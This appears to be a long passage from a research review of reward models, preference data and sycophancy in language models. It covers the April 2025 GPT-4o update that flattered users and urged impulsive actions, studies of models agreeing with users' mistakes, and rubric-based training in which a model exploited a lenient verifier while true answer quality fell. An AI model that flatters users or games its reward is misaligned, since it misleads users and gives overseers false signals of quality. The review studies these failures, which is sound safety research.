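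People don't always prefer longer text. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) used Movva and colleagues' method to compare human choices with those of language models acting as judges. On a Reddit forum for academic advice, people preferred shorter and more casual comments than GPT-5.1 did. However, GPT-5.1 agreed with the Reddit users only about 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. In the paper's main data, humans and models agreed about 70% of the time, and accidentally reversed labels would turn 70% into 30%. The two groups may really have opposite preferences, but I would check the labels before relying on this finding.

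### When the description names the wrong quality

In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, probably because raters objected to answers that changed the subject. When a user asked what to wear to a formal event, the losing answer urged them to rent an outfit or buy second-hand. When another asked how to build a website, the losing answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of these raters described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who ask about it.

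Irrelevance may not fully explain the effect, because the effect also varied with raters' politics. The regression cannot settle this, because it finds features that correlate with choices, and Movva and colleagues say these may not be the causes.

A description can also pass step 4 while leaving most of the feature's variation unexplained. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the average over all features was 0.33. Movva and colleagues treat descriptions as a starting point and advise reading examples with a range of feature values, which is how they found the problem with sustainability.

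Wedgwood and colleagues found that the features that better predicted judges' choices were harder to describe. On 27,734 pairs judged by three language models, features from a sparse autoencoder predicted the choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66, and 18 of the 32 were describable. Features taken from a network trained to predict the choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of them were describable. Much of what predicts a judge's "better" therefore has no short English description, or at least none that a language model could find from five examples.

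### Opening the reward model

All these features come from a separate embedding model's representations of the answers. They show what correlated with raters' choices, but not what a reward model learned from those choices. To find that out, researchers have to look at the reward model's own activations.

Zhang and colleagues build a reward model, SARM, around a sparse autoencoder. They train the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discard the later layers, and compute the reward directly from the features:

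r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

Each weight w comes from training on preference data in the usual way. Only about 0.3% of the features can be active for any one answer, so a developer can trace a score to a limited number of them. This design did not make the model worse. The version with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, against 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size cut its score to 68.4.

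To test whether one safety-related feature influences the reward, the researchers multiplied its weight. Scores for safe answers to safety questions rose, while all other scores barely moved. Some scores were bound to change because the reward is a weighted sum, but the test also shows that the feature is mostly active in safe answers to safety questions. However, the comparison group combined unsafe answers with all the answers to unrelated questions, which could hide a change in the unsafe answers' scores.

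The names of SARM's features may also be misleading. GPT-4o described one rewarded feature as concerning ethics and privacy, but the text that activates it includes a stock line inviting the user to ask more questions. A penalised feature for "derogatory and offensive" content activates on a mild joke about tourists in a bar. If the first feature partly measures polite endings, a chatbot could earn reward by adding one.

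Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, examine reward models that were trained in the ordinary way on about 102,000 safety comparisons. For each of 16,384 features, they add up its activation over all chosen answers (h⁺) and over all rejected ones (h⁻), and calculate

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. They then ask GPT-4o which of the high-scoring features concern safety, and keep 32. With these they rank the training pairs by how clearly the chosen answer is the safer one. Removing the lowest-ranked 4% and training again raised the safety score of the smaller model from 92.3 to 94.2 and that of the larger from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing a random 4% gave 93.0 and 94.3. Removing more than 4% brought no further gain.

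GPT-4o described their top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harm, but the feature's s is +0.59, so it is more active in the *chosen* answers, which are mostly the safe ones. It may track answers that name a harm in order to reject it. A developer who read only the description would expect the reward model to penalise this feature.

Other work tries to remove unwanted features from existing reward models. *SteerRM* (2026) compares answers that differ only in format or style, identifies the features that change, and suppresses them while the model scores answers, without retraining it. These pairs serve the same purpose for formatting as the second hundred dishes did for sweetness. However, *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying reward models, notes that even the full set of sparse features leaves a small part of the variation in reward unexplained.

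### Showing people what a model has inferred

Wojtowicz and colleagues work in the other direction, from words to vectors, and let people correct the result. A language model reads 100 pairs of options and gives five reasons for choosing each option. It condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "humor intensity" for films or "privacy" for moral dilemmas, and compares options on each dimension. The researchers turn these comparisons into scores and, for each dimension, fit a direction in an embedding space that predicts the scores. They model a person's preferences using only these directions.

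They tested this in two pre-registered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Everyone made 20 choices, and one group did nothing else. A second group saw three inferences after each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity", and could confirm or remove each one. A third group could change the strength of each inference on a five-level scale. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices the model had not been fitted to.

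| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding confirmed or removed inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Adding inferences with adjusted strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

These gains start from a low baseline. In the researchers' simulations of the same tasks, random dimensions predicted 52% to 57% of choices, and named dimensions predicted 56% to 65%.

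Not all of the gain in the top row comes from the words. Principal component analysis, with the same number of unnamed dimensions, did as well on films and only somewhat worse on dilemmas. So using dimensions that people can read didn't reduce accuracy, but unnamed dimensions provided most of the advantage over random ones. The gains from feedback also depend on how heavily the model weights that feedback. The table uses weights tuned on other participants. With the weights used during the experiments, the four gains from feedback shrank to between 0.1 and 1.8 points.

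For chatbot answers, the method looks much weaker. Its 15 dimensions, including "conciseness", "clarity" and "depth", captured about 6% of the variance in the answers' embeddings, compared with 15% to 17% in the other domains. The best 15 directions would have captured about 43%, so the named dimensions miss most of the variation that 15 directions could capture. They also overlap more with one another. The 6% figure measures variation between answers, not its effect on people's choices, and a small part of that variation could still decide most choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test this with participants.

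### What stated reasons are worth

Asking people to confirm an inference assumes that they know why they chose as they did. Nisbett and Wilson gave reason to doubt this in 1977. As Wu recounts, they asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position. They explained their choices by supposed differences between the stockings.

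In a similar test, Wu had fifty people compare pairs of chatbot answers and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

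The figure of 91% for unnoticed swaps probably overstates how bad people are at noticing them. The page showed one answer without its letter, so participants had few clues that it had been swapped. Two in five participants showed some awareness of the swaps, in some cases only in a questionnaire afterwards, and some explanations fitted the answer the person had actually chosen. Many pairs may also have been hard to choose between, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. The experiment shows that raters can give a fluent reason for a choice they never made, but not that their original choices were meaningless.

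The most encouraging result in Movva and colleagues' study comes from explanations that some Community Alignment raters wrote for their preferences, which the method never used. In 5,000 comparisons, a language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, while 33.3% mentioned at least one of four random inactive features. One rater's explanation praised a list of stops on a bike tour, which matched the active feature for lists. Another praised the structure of a plot outline, which did not match because the active feature concerned time management.

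Raters mention real differences between the answers far more often than chance would explain, but a reason invented after the choice could easily pass this test. Wu's participants often mentioned real differences too when they described the swapped answer. The matching also ignored direction, so praise for a list would count as a match with a feature for avoiding lists.

It is more telling if a stated reason helps predict the person's *other* choices, and Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence of this. Feedback improved predictions in three of the four cases, though even this may overstate the participants' insight. The model had computed its suggestions from their choices, and the comparison model ignored those suggestions, so someone who confirmed every suggestion without reading it would still have changed the predictions, perhaps for the better.

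Agreement with a description is even weaker evidence. Film viewers who could confirm or remove inferences about their tastes clearly preferred the resulting summary, but it predicted their choices no better than the model without feedback. They may have liked it because they had helped write it.

Raters may have no reason for some of their choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot based on how the question is framed. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Asking those raters to explain their choices would not necessarily have revealed more about what they wanted.

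Wu suggests that raters state their criteria before they choose. They then couldn't invent a criterion to fit an answer they had already picked, and a developer could check whether their choices followed the stated criteria.

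## "Helpful": approval, flattery and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

When raters explain their choices, the developer can check their wording, but chatbot users mostly leave only a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI used this feedback to help train an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call *sycophancy*.

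### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and, on 2 May, the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to the second post, the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

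OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Adding a signal can change which answer scores higher even if the old signals stay the same. In an invented example, a user describes a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.56. If each has 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.65 to 0.60.

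Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. A small group of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real traffic, and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while but had no launch test for it. It gave the good results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

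OpenAI is more certain about what it did than about why the model changed:

| Statement | How sure OpenAI is |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal from users' thumbs | Stated as fact |
| Each change had looked beneficial on its own | Stated as fact |
| No launch test tracked sycophancy | Stated as fact |
| The changes together may have tipped the model into sycophancy | "Early assessment" |
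| They weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check | Belief |
| Users' feedback amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI is blunter in the earlier post, where it attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post reports an experiment in which the company retrained the model without one of the changes, so the thumbs signal is a plausible but unproven cause.

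### What a thumbs-up records

The update succeeded in the sense that people in the trial approved of the new model. A thumbs-up records that a user approved of an answer soon after reading it. But OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to help people explore ideas and make decisions, and someone who is thinking of quitting a job may enjoy an answer that leads to a worse decision. Approval was a stand-in for help. The two usually go together, and OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Approval stops tracking help when the user is mistaken and would rather not hear it, because a user can give a thumbs-down out of dislike for being corrected as well as for a real error.

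The A/B test was poorly suited to revealing this because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which depend on what people like. It was like testing the sweetness probe on more dishes from the first hundred. Only the expert testers, who were checking whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended, noticed a problem.

### Earlier evidence from raters and reward models

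Researchers already had evidence that raters reward agreement. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 qualities, then used the results to predict which answer raters had chosen. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors, though no single quality changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

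They also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. The sycophantic answers were unusually convincing because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts with the help of another reward model. We can therefore infer little about everyday answers from these figures, which partly reflect the general appeal of persuasive wrong answers.

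As Claude 2 was trained on the reward model, it more often repeated users' mistakes, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. But this happened less often when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of several answers from an older model.

Two studies from late 2026 question how much people's preferences are to blame for sycophancy. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge whether a user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer supported it. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

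| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF better than Arena, where the widest gap in the main results is for moral claims that are wrong. Arena is probably the closest comparison for ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because both have ordinary users judge answers to their own questions.

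Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Developers usually train a model on example answers before training it on preferences. After training on examples alone, the models already scored at least 92% as high on three tests of sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

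Yang and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences may have influenced the example answers indirectly, because larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of them. The study also doesn't rule out thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a cause of the April problem. GPT-4o may well have been somewhat sycophantic before then, but that would not explain why the update made it noticeably more so.

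### Agreement and praise inside a model

OpenAI described the withdrawn model as "overly flattering or agreeable". Flattery and agreeableness could be one problem or two. To test whether models represent them separately, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) defines three behaviours. Let c be the user's claim, y the model's answer and y* the correct answer.

- *Sycophantic agreement*: y = c, but c ≠ y*. The user says that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model agrees.
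- *Genuine agreement*: y = c = y*. The user says 6, and the model agrees.
- *Sycophantic praise*: the answer includes exaggerated praise such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the user is right.

The researchers built examples from simple sums and eight sets of facts, and varied separately whether the user was right and whether the answer contained praise. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer, so it could not have agreed with an error out of ignorance. They computed a concept vector for each behaviour from the difference in average activations.

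In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with a correct claim and agreeing with a mistake were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat in later layers. So the model first represents agreement in general, and only later separates the two kinds. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

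The researchers then steered the models along each direction. They raised sycophantic agreement and praise, and lowered genuine agreement because it was already at its maximum. The table gives average changes over all layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
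| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

As a further check, the researchers removed one behaviour's directions from the activations. In the later layers, this made that behaviour undetectable but left the others easy to detect. Steering was less precise on harder questions about popular myths. There, steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed anything else, and the ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9.

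This is good evidence of a split, so a developer who trains a model to agree less may stop it from confirming things that are true, and may leave the flattery untouched. But the direction for sycophantic agreement could partly represent falsehood rather than agreement with users, because agreeing with a mistake in these examples also means stating something false. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave its relation to honesty open. They also counted all lavish praise as sycophantic, even when it was deserved. In a later paper, *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), they instead judge praise against the quality of the user's work and the ability expected of that user.

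Agreement with errors and agreement with opinions may also be separate, but this depends on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examines conversations in which a user pushes back after the model has corrected a false claim or declined to take sides. The directions for giving in on facts and on opinions had a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B but −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B, where a probe trained on facts had an AUROC of only 0.61 on opinions. Using two separate vectors on Llama reduced giving in on opinions to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined vector, but the difference on facts was small (9% compared with 11%).

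### From a description to a persona vector

Vennemeyer and colleagues decided in advance which behaviours to separate. A more automatic method starts from a written description of a trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced it in 2025 under the name *persona vectors*, and Lambert explains how it works:

1. A developer writes a name and a description, such as "sycophancy: excessive agreeableness and flattery".
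2. A strong language model turns the description into pairs of instructions, one that encourages the trait and one that discourages it.
3. The model under study answers questions under both kinds of instruction.
4. The developer averages the activations over the tokens of each answer, then computes a concept vector that points from the discouraged answers to the encouraged ones.

Nobody has to label examples by hand. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant in which a judge model discards answers that make no sense or fail to show the trait. Developers can use the resulting vector to steer the model. They can also predict how strongly an answer will show the trait by measuring how far the activation at the end of the prompt lies along the vector.

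They can also screen training data by measuring how far each example's activations differ from the base model's along the vector. A large difference suggests that training on the example may shift the model towards the trait. According to Lambert, this catches examples that filters based on language models miss. Such a screen might have flagged flattering answers before a developer rewarded them, if the vector measured flattery.

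The description in step 1 already combines agreeableness with flattery, and flattery may affect the result more. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) describes a set of answers written at seven levels of sycophancy. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 4 on several qualities. Scores for flattery, over-eagerness and positive tone rose by about 0.83 per level, but scores for agreement with the user's beliefs rose by only 0.15. A vector fitted to such answers would probably measure enthusiasm more than agreement.

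Even a vector built only from examples of agreement can respond to tone. Yang and colleagues built one from multiple-choice questions in which one option matched the user's stated opinion, then used it to score training data. The highest-scoring datasets tended to be subjective and full of words like "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while the lowest-scoring ones were drier and more factual. A developer who removed the highest-scoring data might lose a lot of cheerful writing and keep a sober paragraph that endorses a user's mistake. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025), a preliminary study of small models, also reports that a sycophancy vector aligned most closely with one for extraversion.

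The method can also miss parts of the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the sycophantic answers they used to build their vectors into three types: validating the user's emotions, avoiding direct criticism, and accepting a doubtful premise. Emotional validation was rare, perhaps because of the questions they asked. A vector built from those answers might therefore be a poor guide to how GPT-4o validated people's doubts.

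Such vectors can still steer well. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) used a persona vector to reduce Qwen2.5-7B's sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7 out of 100. To test how much of the model's ordinary sycophancy depends on that direction, they instructed it to be sycophantic, then replaced only the part of its activation along the vector, at one layer, with the value from a run with the opposite instruction. This removed 29.7% of the shift towards sycophantic answers. Replacing everything except that part removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole activation at that layer removed 80.8%. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a crude vector can still work because, when the examples mix several behaviours, the average difference overlaps with the directions for all of them.

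### Sycophancy in later models

Sycophancy continued after the rollback. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 measurement in which models agreed 63.7% of the time on average when a user simply stated a wrong belief. The averages for the seven model families ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages written to invite undeserved agreement. The rate of undeserved agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9% across models, so heavy sycophancy is avoidable. On average, the models wrongly agreed with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it.

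The researchers also placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message. This increased undeserved agreement in every model. The average increase was 7.0 points, but it was only 0.3 in Claude 4.6 Opus and as much as 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The users were invented, so the figures don't show how often this happens in practice, but they make OpenAI's remark about memory more credible.

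### Users who want agreement

Some people like what researchers call sycophancy, and they are not obviously wrong to. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was the most popular, chosen by 54.6%. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also reports a clear preference for unconditional validation, even though such validation can harm users' judgement. In online discussions of ChatGPT collected for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users feared that constant validation would encourage bad decisions, while others valued it as support for people with depression or trauma.

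Part of the dispute is over the word "helpful", which can mean good company or good advice. A click doesn't record which one the user meant. If someone who is grieving wants comfort and gets it, calling the answer sycophantic because it offers no criticism seems wrong. But the people who chose the sycophantic assistant mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

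People apply "sycophantic" to an equally mixed set of chatbot traits. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides people's ratings into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People trusted a chatbot less if it seemed obsequious and more if it seemed excited. Uncritical agreement was unrelated to trust, but chatbots that seemed to agree uncritically also seemed more empathetic. A developer who removed all three traits would remove some that users have good reason to like.

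Words such as "supportive" cause the same problem when a language model interprets them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for "supportiveness" without mentioning sycophancy. Its criteria rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". The researchers trained a small Llama model on criteria like these for each of 20 values, and again on criteria for the opposite of each value. Undeserved agreement averaged 39.9% after training on the values and 36.9% after training on their opposites. The researchers had picked values likely to increase undeserved agreement. When they chose 20 values at random, some increased it and others reduced it.

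What users want is a good defence of warmth but a weaker defence of agreeing with their mistakes, and a model can be warm without doing so. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes one test assistant that supports the user but leaves room for independent feedback, and another that agrees with the user even against the facts. Training a model to be warm without agreeing with mistakes takes care, because models trained to be warmer have also made more factual errors.

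OpenAI proposed to let users choose among several personalities, because one default can't suit 500 million weekly users. That would help people who disagree about tone, but it would not protect someone who picks the most agreeable personality and then asks whether to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should catch some answers that users like at first and regret after acting on them, but not those whose harm the user never notices.

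## Rubrics: training a model on written criteria

Developers can't tell from a thumbs-up what the user liked about an answer. To reward particular qualities, they can write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for one question. A second model, the *verifier*, marks each criterion as met or not met for each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use rubrics for questions, such as medical ones, whose answers a program can't check the way it can check a sum.

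A reward model trained on preference data has to infer why raters chose an answer. A rubric states the reasons, but the reward still depends on how the verifier applies the rubric's wording and on which criteria the rubric omits.

### From criteria to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward for an answer as

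R = [Σ w·g (criteria with positive weight) + Σ |w|·(1 − g) (criteria with negative weight)] / Σ |w|

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the verifier's verdict is yes and 0 if it is no. A negative weight marks a fault, so an answer earns those points by avoiding the fault. R ranges from 0 to 1. During training, the model writes several answers to the same question, and those that score above the group's average become more likely.

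In an invented example, a parent asks how to stop a child's nosebleed. Answer A says to pinch the soft part of the nose for one minute with the head tilted back. Answer B says to pinch it and lean the child forward, but doesn't say for how long.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to pinch the soft part of the nose | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Says how long to keep pinching | 3 | Yes | No |
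| Says how to position the head | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Answer A gets full marks, although one minute is usually too short and tilting the head back lets blood run down the throat. The verifier applied the rubric correctly, because the rubric only requires an answer to give a time and a position, whether or not they are right.

A better rubric would require "at least ten minutes" and "leaning forward", and Answer A should then score 0.5. But an inaccurate verifier might still give it 1.0 because it mentions a time and a position. Improving the rubric would not correct that error, so Mahmoud and colleagues measure rubric problems and verifier problems separately.

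### When the verifier accepts too much

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. For each subject, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as a reference panel and were not used in training. On a sample of answers, the weak verifier's judgments matched the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong verifier's matched on 92.1% in both subjects.

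Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous check. Then they calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected / weight of all newly credited criteria

| Subject | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
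| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak medical run, nearly two-thirds of the new credit went to criteria that the whole panel judged unmet. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise in medicine.

Results on HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with rubrics that physicians wrote, support these findings. With the weak verifier, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong verifier, it reached 0.316 by the same step. The weak verifier's training reward kept rising even as the score fell, so a developer who watched only that reward would have had no reason to stop training.

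The panel's verdicts can be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the models' verdicts with pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts and scored the agreement out of 100, weighting passes and fails equally. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong verifier about 80, and the weak one 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Since the strong verifier matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, some of the 15–21% may be the panel's mistakes. Those mistakes are less likely to explain the rise from 39% to 65%, because the panel stayed the same and the HealthBench score also fell.

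The researchers had GPT-5.4 write a one-sentence diagnosis of each of the 53,447 cases in which a verifier wrongly gave credit. The diagnoses fell into three types. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Type | Share | What the verifier did | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compound | 36.0% | Accepted part of a requirement that had several parts | The criterion requires pinching and leaning forward, but the answer mentions only pinching |
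| Implicit as explicit | 34.6% | Inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted a claim without the required reason | The criterion requires a reason for leaning forward, but the answer gives none |
| Imprecise verification | 29.4% | Accepted a related but different concept, or anything on the right topic | The criterion requires pinching the soft part of the nose, but the answer says to press the bridge |

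A verifier that accepts a related concept merges two things that the rubric distinguishes, because it gives both the same verdict. This error accounts for about 8% of wrong credits, and matching by broad topic accounts for 21.1%. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect a basic limitation of checking answers against rubrics. However, one model wrote all the diagnoses, which may have made the two verifiers' errors look more alike than they were.

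Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether a verifier gives credit only when an answer contains the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it while keeping the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the two verifiers gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Any required content that GPT-5.5 failed to delete would inflate the first two figures, but GPT-5.5 would have to miss a lot of it to explain rates this high.

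In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model replies only that guidelines differ between regions, but the verifier gives it credit for asking.

### When the rubric leaves things out

Even a strong verifier can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three judges compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong verifier with the original model's answers. When the judges had the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. The judges also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

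| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The judges without the rubric still had written instructions to mark down padding, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The comparison is therefore between two sets of criteria, and these judges' criteria were likely to favour the original model's shorter answers. Their instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but different ones might have produced a smaller reversal.

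The proposed cause is that rubrics mostly reward an answer for what it includes. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including content such as a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that the answer avoided something. The imbalance is understandable, since it is much easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways it could mislead.

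Over training, completeness became a proxy for quality. The share of criteria about what to include that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria about correctness and things to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which a model can provide by adding a stock sentence. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more incorrect claims.

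All this evidence is correlational. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and things to avoid, and the trained model's overall score on its questions fell by only 0.24. That fits the explanation, but the model had still trained on the unbalanced rubrics, so the smaller fall may be due to the questions. Training a second model on rubrics with more penalties would be a better test, which Mahmoud and colleagues suggest but did not try. They also ran each training configuration only once.

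### Whether model judges read criteria as people do

These studies mostly use models to check models, which is safe only if the models interpret a criterion as a person would. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared four model judges with human labels in autumn 2026. Three were ordinary language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The fourth, Jev, was a *decision model*, which gives a probability for each permitted answer without writing text. All four judged the same 5,003 text-criterion pairs, which came from nine sets. In seven of the sets, most criteria had graded levels rather than just yes or no.

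The table shows average agreement on those seven sets, measured with a form of kappa that gives large disagreements more weight than small ones (1 is perfect agreement). The last column compares each human rater with the average of the others.

| Set | Judges with one another | Judges with human labels | One rater with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE, essays by learners of English | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
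| FED, single chatbot replies | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| FED, whole conversations | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| HelpSteer2, assistants' replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
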